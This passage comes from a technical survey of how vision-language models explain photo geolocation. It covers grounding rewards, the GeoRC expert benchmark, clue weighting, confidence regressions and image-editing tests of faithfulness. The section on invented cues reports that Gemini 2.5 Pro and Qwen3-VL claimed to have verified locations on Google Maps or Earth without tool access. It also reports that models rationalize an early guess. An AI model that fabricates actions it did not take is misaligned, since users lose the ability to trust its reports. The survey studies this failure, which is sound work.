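| Bollard, spruces, field | 0.80 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| The same, with the bollard described as German | 0.80 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| Bollard, spruces, field and the invented road sign | 0.65 | 3/5 | 0.39 |
| Bollard, spruces, field and the real chapel | 0.80 | 3/5 | 0.48 |

The invented sign lowers the reward, as Yu and colleagues intended. The chapel also lowers it because the reference chain omits it, even though a chapel might be more informative about the region than a field. Calling the bollard German doesn't lower the reward as long as the program extracts "bollard" in both cases. The reward therefore measures whether a cue is grounded, and only at the level of object names. It doesn't measure whether the cue helps distinguish one location from another, or whether the prediction depended on it.

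It also can't remove a cue that the reference chain itself invented. If every entity in the model's chain also appears in the reference, the formula reduces to

$$R_{\text{vis}}=\frac{1}{|E^*|}\sum_{e\in E}G(e,I)$$

Naming one more entity from the reference can then never lower the reward. If the reference had named the nonexistent road sign instead of the farmhouse, a chain that repeated the sign would earn 0.65, and one that left it out would earn 0.60.

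Yu and colleagues generated the reference chains automatically. For about 16,000 of their 51,000 photographs, they also added cues taken from similar photographs. They removed explicit details, such as the wording of a sign, and kept general remarks, such as those on architectural style, that applied to at least two of three similar photographs. This is a sensible way to teach a model about regional styles, but a remark that fits two similar photographs may not fit the one it is added to.

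Removing the grounding reward lowered Geo-ADAPT's accuracy on Im2GPS3k from 45.3% to 43.7% at 25 km and from 77.9% to 76.8% at 750 km, a difference of about 33 photographs. On Yu and colleagues' own test set, city accuracy fell from 55.8% to 53.9%. Leaving out the cues from similar photographs lowered accuracy at 750 km by 2.5 points, more than removing the reward did, even though these cues have the weakest connection to the picture.

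Yu and colleagues take the loss of accuracy as a sign that the grounding reward ties the reasoning to visual evidence, which supports their goal of reducing hallucination. But these figures count only correct locations, and a model can name more places correctly while inventing just as many signs, as in the second answer in the GRPO example. Counting the invented objects in reasoning chains generated with and without the reward would test the claim directly.

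Geo-ADAPT also drops the grounding reward after the first three passes over the training data, along with a reward for choosing a suitable length of reasoning. In the last two passes, the reward depends only on the predicted location, so only the penalty for drifting from the earlier model discourages the model from inventing a road sign again.

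## Stated reasoning compared with human experts

Geo-ADAPT's grounding reward compares a model's reasons with a reference chain generated by another model, so the model can be rewarded for repeating a cue that the other one invented. People skilled at locating photographs could supply better references. *GeoRC* collects 800 reasoning chains that three top GeoGuessr players wrote for 500 scenes from the game, and scores VLMs by how closely their stated reasons match the players'. A match suggests that the VLM has noticed what a skilled person would notice, but it doesn't show that the cue affected the VLM's prediction.

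### How experts explain a guess

Two of the players, Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam, rank in the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players, and the third, Radu Casapu, won the game's World Cup in 2025. All three wrote chains for the same 150 scenes and divided the remaining 350 among themselves. They also helped develop the benchmark.

The guidelines ask the experts to describe a visible feature and then say roughly where in the world it occurs. For example, they should describe a short bollard with a vertical reflector and a black cap, then add that such bollards stand in Austria and the former Yugoslav countries, rather than just call it "an Austria bollard". A reader can check the description against the photograph to test whether the cue is grounded, and look up the locations to test whether it is discriminative. The guidelines also ask the experts to say when a cue is weak.

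One chain of reasoning, for a scene in Argentina, combines several weak cues. Double yellow centre lines suggest the Americas. Some utility poles are wooden, in a style common in the United States and Canada, while others are round and concrete, like those in some European countries. Argentina has both, so the mixture points there, although neither type would on its own. A chalet-style house then suggests one of the country's alpine tourist areas, and the dry vegetation and a ridge to the east favour the mountains of Córdoba and San Luis.

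*GeoRC* used a language model to sort the experts' points into categories, with up to three per point. Infrastructure, such as poles and bollards, came up 941 times, vegetation 797 times and language 218 times. Another 308 labels were for details of Google's photography and the game, such as the camera car, the image quality and the roads that Street View covers. These details, like the tape on the roof rack in Ghana, help a GeoGuessr player but not someone trying to locate a tourist's photograph. A VLM that leaves them out loses points on GeoRC, even if a journalist would prefer its explanation.

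### Scoring one chain against another

A grader takes each point in the VLM's chain, looks for support anywhere in the expert's chain, and gives it a score from 0 to 1. Several points in one chain can support the same point in the other. The average over the VLM's points is its precision. The grader then does the same in the other direction, and the average over the expert's points is the recall. If the VLM's chain $C$ has points $c_1,\dots,c_m$, the expert's chain $E$ has points $e_1,\dots,e_n$, and $s(x,Y)$ is the support for point $x$ in chain $Y$, then

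$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s(c_i,E),\qquad R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s(e_j,C)$$

F1 combines the two as usual, and the final guess in each chain doesn't count.

Suppose that an expert and a VLM both explain the photograph of the Czech road, and that the VLM places it in Germany.

| Chain | Point | Support in the other chain |
|---|---|---|
| VLM | A white post with an orange reflector, as in Germany | 1 |
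| VLM | Conifers, typical of southern Germany | 0.75 |
| VLM | A yellow German town sign, which is not in the photograph | 0 |
| Expert | A white post with an orange reflector, as in Czechia | 1 |
| Expert | A round concrete utility pole | 0 |
| Expert | Planted spruces, common in central Europe | 0.75 |
| Expert | A farmhouse with a steep tiled roof | 0 |

The precision is 1.75 / 3, or 58%, and the recall is 1.75 / 4, or 44%. The F1 is 50%, which is higher than the average F1 of any VLM tested in *GeoRC*. Yet this chain misidentifies the bollard, includes a sign that isn't in the image and supports the wrong country.

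The misread bollard gets full marks because, under the guidelines, human graders judge the visible feature and ignore the region that the chain connects with it. In the guidelines' example, white outer lines "typical of Africa" count as a match for white outer lines "typical of the Middle East". The invented sign gets 0, but so would a real sign that the expert hadn't mentioned. The score is therefore only indirect evidence that a cue is present in the image or helps distinguish locations, and is reliable to the extent that experts rarely cite absent or useless cues.

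Two real reasoning chains for a scene in the Philippines, one from a VLM and one from a human expert, scored 38% when an expert graded them. Both cited a basketball hoop, coconut palms, bamboo and a two-storey house. The VLM also mentioned concrete utility poles and a yellow centre line. The expert described white dashes beside a solid yellow-orange line, a layout the Philippines shares with Argentina and Uruguay. The expert also noted a utility pole with its middle insulator raised above the crossbar. Both chains covered the road and the poles, but the expert gave details that narrow down the country.

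Grading thousands of chains by hand would take too long, so a small text model, Qwen3-4B, does most of the grading. It receives one point from one chain and the whole of the other chain, and returns a score out of 100. Its instructions forbid credit for naming the same country and require both chains to cite the same kind of evidence. The instructions omit the rule about ignoring regions, so the model might lower the score for the German reading of the bollard.

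GeoRC tested the judge by comparing its scores with human grades for 225 pairs of chains. The correlation was 0.69, and the scores differed by an average of about 12 points out of 100. Experts who graded the same chains agreed more closely with each other, scoring 0.79 on a related measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The 225 pairs included chains by other experts, by a VLM and by a text model that had not seen the photograph. These chains differ greatly in quality, so the correlation partly reflects the judge's ability to tell them apart, which is easier than ranking two similar VLMs.

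A judge that was also given the photograph did worse, with a correlation of 0.50. This doesn't show that the photograph is unhelpful, because this judge also graded a whole chain at once instead of point by point, which could have made it less accurate. It also deducted extra marks for cues it couldn't find in the photograph, whereas the human grades treat an invented cue and an unshared one alike. Its scores would therefore have differed from the human grades even if it had caught every invented cue.

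### Good guesses with weaker reasons

The table shows average scores out of 100. The developers calculated F1 for each pair of chains before averaging, so the average F1 is lower than the F1 calculated from the average precision and recall.

| Who wrote the chains | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, scored against one another | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3% |
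| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.2 | 44.3 | 42.8 | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.0 | 48.3 | 29.1 | 69.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 35.6 | 25.2 | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 64.4% |
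| Text model told the place but shown no image | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | – |

The practical ceiling is well below 100, because two experts who look at the same scene often mention different things. GPT-4.1 scores 13 points below the experts' 56.7. The most accurate VLMs come much closer to the experts at finding the right country, and one of the three experts, at 90.0%, was slightly less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts' percentages are based on the 150 scenes they all shared, while the VLMs guessed all 500. All the VLMs in the table came out in 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

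GPT-4.1 has the highest F1 of any VLM, but it placed 67 fewer scenes in the right country than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its lead in F1 is too small to matter, since the 95% confidence intervals (42.3 to 45.1 and 42.0 to 44.8) almost coincide. The difference in accuracy is large, so models with similar scores for their reasons can differ considerably in how often they answer correctly. The scoring rule could explain this, because if GPT-4.1 described a road marking correctly but linked it to the wrong country, it would get the scene wrong but could keep much of the credit for the cue.

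Gemini 3 Pro had the highest precision of the VLMs, meaning that a larger share of the points in its explanations matched something an expert had said. It covered less of what the experts said than the other proprietary models did, so its F1 was lower than theirs. Someone who wants a few reliable cues to check might still prefer it.

The small open VLMs scored between 22 and 29, not far above the text model that was given the correct country and city but no photograph. GeoRC concludes that these VLMs extract very little from the image. However, the comparison favors the text model, because the small VLMs guessed the wrong country for 31 to 42% of the scenes. They had to get something from the image to match any of an expert's points.

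The small VLMs' weakness is clearer in their precision, which was lower than the text model's for all four. The text model knew only a scene's location, such as rural Thailand, and listed what is typical there. On average, a larger share of its list matched an expert's than did lists from small VLMs that could see the scene. The small VLMs did better on recall, and Qwen2.5-VL had the highest recall of any VLM. GeoRC reports that Qwen2.5-VL's chains consist mostly of irrelevant features, so the model seems to have matched the experts by listing many features.

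Part of the gap between the VLMs and the experts could come from style. The experts had detailed guidelines on what a good reasoning chain contains, while each VLM got only a short prompt asking for a guess and supporting evidence. GeoRC acknowledges that prompts tailored to each model might bring it closer to the experts. Giving GPT-4.1 the experts' guidelines would be a simple way to test how much of the 13-point gap comes from style.

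### Misread, invented and missing cues

GeoRC classifies mistakes found by reading low-scoring reasoning chains. It presents selected examples without counting how often each type of mistake occurs, so the examples show possible mistakes but not which are most common.

The bollard example used in these sections has a real counterpart, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro described a white roadside post with an orange reflector as the standard German design and placed the scene in rural Germany. The photograph was from Czechia. GeoRC calls this error geographic misattribution, which means treating a feature that several countries share as proof of one. The cue is grounded because the post is visible, but it doesn't distinguish Germany from Czechia, contrary to the model's explanation. A user could discover the mistake by looking up Czech bollards, but only if they thought of Czechia.

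In another scene, from India, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a distant factory as a particular sugar plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt. This is a hallucination by GeoRC's definition, since the plant isn't in the picture. It could mislead even a careful reader, because the picture does show an industrial building, and someone who has never seen the Egyptian plant has no reason to reject the name.

VLMs also described searches that they couldn't have made. For a scene in Ukraine, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to read part of a town's name on a blurry bus stop and then wrote that it had confirmed the exact location on Google Maps, although it had no access to tools. Its country guess was right, so a user who checked only the answer would have had no reason to doubt the search. Qwen3-VL claimed to have examined Google Earth for an Australian scene and placed it in Canterbury, New Zealand, around the town of Featherston,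 which is on a different island from Canterbury.

Another type, which GeoRC calls axiomatic irrelevance, is the statement that is true but nearly useless. For example, Llama 3.2 wrote that the blue sky with white clouds was consistent with the climate of Victoria, Australia. A check that the objects mentioned are in the picture, like the grounding rewards of GLOBE and Geo-ADAPT, would pass this cue if it recognises sky.

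The experts' chains also include details that the VLMs left out. In a scene from Panama, an expert noticed yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge. In one from Norway, an expert cited distant snow poles and faint dashed lines along the edge of the road, which are longer than Sweden's. GeoRC suggests that the VLMs' image encoders may lose such details because they cover few pixels. It tested Gemma 3 on smaller copies of two photographs. In one of them, the model recognised an American stop sign at full size and answered Vermont, but at 256 by 256 pixels it reported a red traffic bollard and answered the Cotswolds in England.

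This shows that Gemma invents or misreads cues when the picture is too small, even though people could still make out the sign. It doesn't show why VLMs miss snow poles in full-size images. They might encode the poles but omit them from their output, perhaps because people rarely mention snow poles when describing photographs.

GeoRC reports that the VLMs' text tends to jump to a conclusion and then rationalize it. The prompt may encourage this, since it asks for the location before the evidence. The order of the text is also weak evidence of how models such as GPT-5 reached their answers, because they reason out of view before writing. The examples do include chains that fit a wrong answer too neatly, but the text would be the same whether the model chose Egypt first and then found a sugar plant, or misread the factory as a sugar plant and concluded Egypt from it.

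### High agreement without the photograph

Two of GeoRC's baselines were text models that never saw the image. The one that was given the location scored 18.1, although none of the cues it stated came from the photograph. The other paraphrased an expert's reasoning chain and scored 97.9. An explanation can therefore match an expert's almost perfectly without being faithful to how its writer would locate the image.

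Low agreement is also ambiguous, because the experts list only enough cues to reach their guess, and a VLM could get a low score by naming different but equally good ones. GeoRC describes it as possible but unlikely that two chains of true statements would reach the same country with no overlap. Partial overlap is common even among experts, who average 56.7.

The experts also sometimes had information that the VLMs lacked. GeoGuessr shows players a compass, and some of the experts' reasoning chains use it to determine the hemisphere from the sun or to match a road's direction to a map. The expert who described the Argentine scene used the angles of the ridge and the road to suggest Provincial Route 1 in San Luis. Without a compass, the VLMs could not have made this argument from the same evidence.

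*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later GeoRC score that is higher than the experts'. At face value, its system, GeoSkill, agrees with the experts more than they agree with one another. GeoSkill gives a VLM written geographic rules that a language model has extracted from experts' explanations. Its reported F1 is 60.3, with a precision of 58.6 and a recall of 63.2.

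The other scores that Yang and colleagues report make this hard to believe. They give GeoCLIP an F1 of 48.9, higher than any VLM in GeoRC's table, although GeoCLIP outputs only coordinates and no reasons to score. They also give GeoReasoner 46.5. They don't name the judge they used, so their scale may differ from GeoRC's, and the 60.3 can't be compared with the experts' 56.7.

GeoSkill may also have had an unfair advantage. Its initial rules come from explanations by GeoGuessr champions, and Yang and colleagues do not describe a separate set of scenes for testing. If the rules came from the GeoRC chains that also serve as references, GeoSkill's output would partly repeat the experts' own words. The comparison with a version without rules is more informative because both versions use the same VLM, Qwen3.5-122B, and presumably the same judge. The version without rules scored 56.9. GeoSkill's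 rules added 3.4 points to that score, while randomly chosen rules added 0.7.

Yang and colleagues also analysed two of GeoSkill's errors. In one, the system settled early on Kazakhstan and kept that answer despite later evidence that fitted Kyrgyzstan. In the other, it chose the United Arab Emirates from features common around the Gulf, then explained the rest of the scene to fit that choice without ruling out Oman, the correct answer. In both cases the system gave a coherent explanation for the wrong country, which resembles the rationalizing that GeoRC's developers describe.

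### Clues taken from videos

Videos in which people work out where a photograph was taken are another source of human reasoning. Qian and colleagues used them to build the street-level half of EarthWhere, the benchmark on which deeper reasoning did not consistently improve answers to country questions. They collected 503 videos in English and Chinese, had Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribe them and extract possible clues, and recruited seven doctoral students to check the results. This left 310 images with 861 clues.

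They kept only features visible in the image and removed the conclusions the people in the videos drew from them. An annotation might mention the shape of a pole but not the country it suggests. A VLM can then get credit for noticing the pole even if it reasons about it differently. A language model, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides whether the VLM's reasoning used each clue to narrow down the location or support the conclusion. The plain "thinking score" is the share of clues the VLM used.

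Some clues are worth much more than others, so Qian and colleagues also calculated a weighted score. For a set of clues $C$, they asked the judge how good an answer each subset $S$ would allow, and called the result $v(S)$. The weight of clue $i$ is its Shapley value, which is the average improvement from adding that clue to the others over every possible order:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{|C|!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(B_\pi\cup\{i\})-v(B_\pi)\Big)$$

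The sum runs over every order $\pi$ of the clues, $|C|!$ is the number of orders, and $B_\pi$ is the set of clues that come before clue $i$ in that order. In an invented example, a photograph has two clues, a town sign and some spruces. The sign alone allows an answer of quality 0.6, the spruces alone 0.1, and the two together 0.8, because the spruces rule out a town of the same name further south. The sign adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its weight is the average, 0.65. The spruces add 0.1 or 0.2, so their weight is 0.15. A chain that mentions only the spruces gets a plain score of 0.5 but a weighted score of 0.15.

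The weights are meant to measure how much a clue narrows down the location, which GeoRC's scoring largely ignores. But they are based on Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of how well the photograph could be located from each combination of clues, not on tests in which someone tries to do so. If Gemini underestimates how informative snow poles are, their weight will be too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models tested, and its plain scores were among the highest, so a preference for its own way of describing clues may have helped it.

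Qian and colleagues then examined whether reasoning chains that used more of the clues led to better answers. Across 16 combinations of model and search setting, the correlation between the weighted thinking score and the answer score ranged from 0.12 to 0.39. Even at the highest correlation, the thinking score accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the answer score. Weighting the clues raised the correlation in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the average increase across all 16 was 0.03.

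GPT-5 had the lowest correlations, which Qian and colleagues attribute to the model showing only a summary of its reasoning. On the YouTube images with text answers, GPT-5 with web search and a low reasoning setting had an answer score of 81.9% and a thinking score of 0.18. At the high setting, the thinking score rose to 0.32 while the answer score fell to 75.6%. A low thinking score can therefore mean that the model missed the clues or just that it didn't mention them, and a user who sees only the summary can't tell which.

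Qian and colleagues interpret a higher correlation as more faithful reasoning, but differences in difficulty between photographs could also produce a correlation. A VLM can easily describe the signs and find the place in a sharp photograph of a busy street, and will do worse at both tasks in a blurred photograph of a field. The scores would then rise and fall together even if the description had no effect on the answer. To test whether it has an effect, researchers would need to change the clues or the text for a given photograph.

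One of their experiments comes closer to this by adding one to three of the annotated clues, chosen at random, to the question. Answer scores generally rose with the number of clues, although GPT-4o's fell. This suggests that the clues contain useful information that some VLMs hadn't fully used. It doesn't show that a VLM relies on the same clues when it finds and writes them down itself.

Results also differed between the two video platforms. The YouTube images come mostly from Europe and America, and the Bilibili images mostly from China. The average answer score was 67.1% for the YouTube images and about 20% for the Bilibili images, while the average thinking score fell less steeply, from 0.60 to 0.36. The VLMs may have noticed many of the clues in the Chinese scenes without knowing what they implied. The Bilibili images may also have been harder.

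### Fixed questions and comments from Reddit

Experts' chains and video clues are hard to collect, and other benchmarks use references that are easier to produce. *GeoRC* describes GeoChain (2025) as asking the same 21 questions, in four categories, about every image in its dataset, with a segmentation model providing the answers to questions about the scene. Using the same questions lets researchers compare models step by step and see, for instance, whether one repeatedly gets the same question wrong. But the questions also limit what counts as evidence. A segmentation model with one class for poles can't identify a raised middle insulator, and none of the 21 questions will suit every photograph equally well.

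GeoGuess (2025) includes GeoExplain, a dataset of explanations built from Reddit comments. The explanations can mention anything the writer noticed, so they aren't limited to a fixed list, but their structure and quality vary. GeoGuess scores a model's text by how closely it resembles the comments, using measures such as ROUGE, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which compares word embeddings. GeoRC objects that nobody has calibrated these measures against expert grades for this task.

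The Czech bollard shows the problem with measuring word overlap. "The white post has an orange reflector, as in Germany" shares nine of its ten words with the same sentence ending in "Czechia", so the two would score as nearly identical. An accurate description of the post in other words would score much lower. GeoRC's judge gave the paraphrased chains a score of 97.9, which indicates that it can recognise a paraphrase, but GeoRC's human guidelines also treat the German and Czech readings as equivalent.

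### Predicting success from stated cues

Researchers can also study stated reasons without a reference chain, by recording which kinds of cue a model mentions and checking how accurate its predictions are when it mentions them. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for models from 2024 in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*. They collected 1,602 Street View images from 88 countries and asked each VLM to explain its reasoning before it guessed. Another model then labelled each explanation with any of 12 categories, such as signage, vegetation, architecture and shadows.

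Both the VLMs and the eight human volunteers made smaller errors when they cited signage or language. Vegetation was a common cue but harder to use, and GPT-4o did better with it than the volunteers did. For most categories of cue, however, a VLM's error was close to its overall average, so a mention of architecture, for example, was little help in judging whether to trust the predicted location.

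GPT-4o most often mentioned roads, urban layout, architecture and vegetation, and the GeoRC experts also wrote mostly about infrastructure, vegetation and architecture. Despite this apparent similarity, the VLMs' reasoning chains agree with the experts' far less than the experts' chains agree with one another. Much of the difference lies within a category, so counting categories can't reveal it. In the Philippine example, the VLM and the expert both discussed utility poles, but only the expert mentioned the insulator.

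Jay and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's errors correlated at only 0.20 with the volunteers' errors on the same images. If both had used the same evidence equally well, they should have found the same photographs hard. The low correlation could mean that GPT-4o uses different evidence, or that it can infer a location from a script or a type of tree when most people can't. The second explanation is at least as likely, because the volunteers had little or no GeoGuessr experience. Jay and colleagues warn that a stated chain of reasoning may not reflect what the model used and may leave out elements that mattered.

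Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, who are not the group behind GeoReasoner, had ten models fill in a form for each photograph. Before giving an address and coordinates, the model had to state whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, whether it was urban or rural, and whether it contained a recognisable landmark, along with other evidence. Their benchmark, IMAGEO-Bench, includes 6,152 street-level images from 123 countries. They then used the model's own statements to predict whether it would name the right city:

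$$P(\text{right city})=\sigma(w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each $x_j$ is 1 if the model made the corresponding statement and 0 if it did not, and $e^{w_j}$ is the factor by which the statement multiplies the odds of success. If this factor were 2 for statements about landmarks, a photograph with a 40% chance of success without such a statement would have a 57% chance with one, if the other statements were the same.

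Nearly all the models named the correct city more often when they described a scene as urban or outdoors, or reported a landmark. Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception, because its landmark reports had little or even a negative association with its success. Li and colleagues found that it reported a landmark in 99.67% of the photographs, compared with 41.77% for the other models. At that rate, about 20 of the street-level images would have no reported landmark. Because the model reports landmarks in almost every image, these reports can't help a user judge which of its predictions to trust, even if many of the landmarks are real.

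The form also had a field for a confidence score from 1 to 5. For GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, predictions with higher confidence were generally more accurate, so the scores could help someone decide which of a model's answers to check first. The scores did not work for comparing models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the highest confidence and o3 the lowest, although they identified the correct city for similar shares of the street-level images (44.1% and 42.0%). The GeoRC experts also state their confidence, as in "100% in Argentina", but GeoRC excludes these conclusions from its scoring.

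Li and colleagues infer from the regressions that the models rely on clear visual anchors such as landmarks. But a model may also report landmarks because it has already recognised the place. For example, a VLM that recognises Prague from its general look may call the castle on the hill a landmark because it already associates the castle with Prague, and describe a similar castle above an unfamiliar town as just a building. Its landmark statements would then predict correct answers very well, even though they didn't lead to those answers.

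## Changing the image or the prompt to test stated reasons

A VLM may answer "Prague" and cite the castle on the hill even if the castle did not influence its prediction. A researcher can test this by removing the castle from the photograph, leaving everything else unchanged, and asking the same question again. If the castle influenced the prediction, the model should be less likely to answer "Prague". This kind of intervention is the most direct test of faithfulness because the researcher changes the supposed cause and observes the effect.

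### What removing a cue can show

The new explanation matters as well as the new prediction.

| Prediction without the castle | New explanation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Does not cite the castle | The castle influenced the prediction |
| Changes | Still cites the castle | The edit influenced the prediction, but the explanation does not depend on what is visible |
| Stays at Prague | Cites something else | The castle had no influence, or other cues made up for its absence |
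| Stays at Prague | Still cites the castle | The model added the castle from what it knows about Prague |

Even a changed prediction doesn't prove that the model relied on the object it cited, because the edit itself may have affected the model, as in the deletion tests on classifiers. Removing an equally conspicuous object that the model did not cite would provide a comparison.

An unchanged prediction is harder to interpret. Suppose a model choosing between Prague and Kraków starts with even odds and has two cues, the castle and a shop sign in Czech, each of which multiplies the odds of Prague by 20. With both cues, the odds are 400 to 1 (a probability of 99.8%). Without the castle, they are 20 to 1 (95%), so the model still answers "Prague". A second model relies only on the sign, so its probability for Prague is 95% with or without the castle. Both models answer "Prague" before and after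 the castle is removed, but the castle is a faithful reason only for the first.

Removing the sign instead would distinguish the two models. The first would stay at 95% because it still has the castle, while the second would fall to 50%. Removing the castle also distinguishes them if probabilities are measured, because the probability falls only for the first model. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which covers general questions about images, uses answer probabilities for this kind of test. Its prompt asks for an explanation that mentions only objects relevant to the decision, then requests the answer in a separate turn. Editing the image can therefore test whether each object named in the explanation affected the decision.

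A researcher can also add a false cue, such as a street sign in Polish. If the prediction moves to Kraków, the model responds to such signs. This doesn't show that it relied on the castle, or even on the Czech sign, in the original photograph.

### A missing storefront and a false plaque

*GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) edits photographs to protect privacy by making them harder for VLMs to locate, but its experiments also test which cues affect a prediction. In one example, a VLM placed a photograph in Columbus, Ohio, and its explanation relied mainly on the Tiffany & Co. and Gucci storefronts. When Xu and colleagues removed the Tiffany storefront, the model still predicted Columbus and cited other cues. When they instead added a plaque reading "PLAZA MARIE JOSE MARTI", the prediction moved to Coral Gables, Florida, about 1,600 km away, and the explanation also changed.

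They interpret the first result as the model giving more weight to the remaining cues. That is possible, but the model may also have made little use of the storefront to begin with. The plaque example shows that a false name can change both the answer and the stated reasons. They compare explanations only in this example, and the rest of their evaluation scores only the predicted location.

For that evaluation, OpenAI's o3 listed the cues in each photograph and estimated how relevant each was. A program ranked the cues, and an image editor made three versions of the photograph based on the top cue: one with that cue removed, one with it replaced, and one with a new cue added. o3 then predicted a location for each version, and Xu and colleagues kept the version whose prediction was furthest from the original. They used 172 photographs in the style of social media posts and 600 street views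 from 60 cities. The table shows how often three models named the right city.

| Model | Social-media photographs, original | Edited | Street views, original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 28.6% | 9.4% | 58.0% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 1.8% | 26.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 11.8% | 67.3% | 26.4% |

The edits work on models other than o3. But since o3 chose the cues, the results for GPT-4o and Gemini don't show whether those models' own stated reasons are faithful.

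For o3, Xu and colleagues also report the effect of each type of edit on the social-media photographs, which is more informative.

| Change to the photograph | Right country | Right city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 28.6% |
| Random noise over the whole picture | 97.1% | 32.6% |
| Top-ranked cue covered by a white patch | 95.5% | 25.4% |
| Top-ranked cue removed | 95.6% | 22.1% |
| Top-ranked cue replaced | 75.9% | 15.4% |
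| New cue added | 71.4% | 13.2% |

Covering the top-ranked cue lowered city accuracy by 3.2 points, a smaller change than the 3.9-point gain that random noise happened to produce. Removing the cue and filling in the background lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. Most of the loss in accuracy came from giving the model false evidence rather than removing the evidence it had cited. Either the photographs usually contained other cues that were good enough, or the top-ranked cue often didn't matter much.

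Accuracy also doesn't reflect every change in the predictions. o3 named the wrong city for 71% of the original photographs, and if an edit changed one of these predictions to another wrong city, the score stayed the same. The share of predictions that changed would be a better measure of a cue's influence.

### How much the ranking says about stated relevance

Xu and colleagues tested their ranking of cues by comparing o3's accuracy after they edited different cues in the photographs. When they edited the top-ranked cue, o3 named the right city for 9.4% of photographs. The figure was 16.3% when they edited a randomly chosen cue, averaged over three runs, and 20.6% when they edited the lowest-ranked cue. Country accuracy followed the same order, at 72.2%, 87.3% and 96.5%.

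It is tempting to conclude that o3 knows which cues it relies on. But the ranking depends mostly on size. For a cue that covers a share $v$ of the picture and has a stated relevance $r$ between 0 and 1, the score is

$$s=0.8(1-v)+0.2r$$

Suppose o3 assigns a relevance of 0.9 to a storefront that covers 25% of the picture and 0.3 to a bollard that covers 1%. The storefront scores 0.60 + 0.18 = 0.78 and the bollard scores 0.79 + 0.06 = 0.85, so the bollard ranks higher despite its much lower relevance rating.

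The top-ranked cues may therefore have been mostly small objects such as signs and plaques, where a false place name fits naturally. The lowest-ranked ones may have been whole buildings or rows of trees. If so, the difference between 9.4% and 20.6% could reflect how easily misleading text can be inserted. A test of o3's stated relevance would edit cues of similar size and type that o3 had rated differently.

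Keeping the most damaging of three edits also exaggerates how much a prediction depends on a cue. Waheed and colleagues found that VLMs can give different locations when someone merely rewords the question, so the largest of three shifts may be considerable even if the edits have no effect. The same selection applied to the top-ranked, random and lowest-ranked cues, so it doesn't explain the differences between them. But it means that 9.4% shows how far o3's accuracy can be pushed down, and the 22.1% after removal is closer to what a test of a stated cue requires.

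### Landmarks that suggest the wrong place

Replicas of the Eiffel Tower have misled several of the models described so far. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, measured this kind of influence by masking the landmark. They ran a VLM on the whole photograph $x$, on the photograph without the landmark, $x_{-r}$, and on the landmark alone. The place that the model predicts from the landmark alone is $y_r$, and the true place is $y_t$. Their two measures, bias intensity (BI) and bias harmfulness (BH), can be written as

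$$\mathrm{BI}=\log\frac{P(y_r\mid x)}{P(y_r\mid x_{-r})},\qquad \mathrm{BH}=\mathrm{BI}-\log\frac{P(y_t\mid x)}{P(y_t\mid x_{-r})}$$

BI measures how much the landmark raises the probability of the place it suggests. BH is BI minus how much the landmark raises the probability of the true place, so it is positive if the landmark raises the probability of the wrong place more than that of the true one.

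In an invented example, a model is given a photograph of the Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas and assigns a probability of 60% to Paris and 20% to Las Vegas. Masking the tower lowers Paris to 6% and raises Las Vegas to 30%. The tower therefore changes the log probability of Paris by log(0.60/0.06), or 2.3, which is BI. It changes the log probability of Las Vegas by log(0.20/0.30), or −0.4, so BH is 2.3 − (−0.4), or 2.7.

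Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark LandmarkBias-3K from 3,000 photographs for which both measures are positive. The median BI is 2.37, so the landmark typically made the place it suggests about 11 times as probable. The median BH is only 0.28, so the landmark typically multiplied the odds of the wrong place over the true one by about 1.3. This suggests that many of the landmarks also made the true place much more probable. A half-timbered house, for example, might suggest the wrong German town but still be good evidence for Germany.

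On this benchmark, GPT-4o placed 30.5% of the photographs within 25 km. Zhou and colleagues' model, HoloGeo, placed 27.3%, compared with 23.6% for GeoAgent, 23.3% for GLOBE and 16.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model HoloGeo was trained from. They see the low scores as evidence of landmark bias. However, they chose the photographs because the landmarks misled a larger version of Qwen2.5-VL, so the scores don't measure how common this bias is. The photographs may also be hard for other reasons. Running each model again with the landmarks masked would show how many of its errors the landmarks caused.

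HoloGeo's training encourages the model to discuss more of the picture. One reward is the share of regions in a reference explanation that the model also marks with boxes. Removing it lowered accuracy at 25 km on the IM2GPS test set from 47.3% to 43.0%, a difference of 10 out of 237 photographs. Like Geo-ADAPT's grounding reward, this one doesn't depend on whether the marked regions influence the prediction.

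Zhou and colleagues write that the models that generated the reference explanations had no access to the true location, but the published prompt gives those models the confirmed country and city and then tells them to work out the answer independently. If the researchers used that prompt, the explanations are post-hoc rationalizations, even if they mention many cues.

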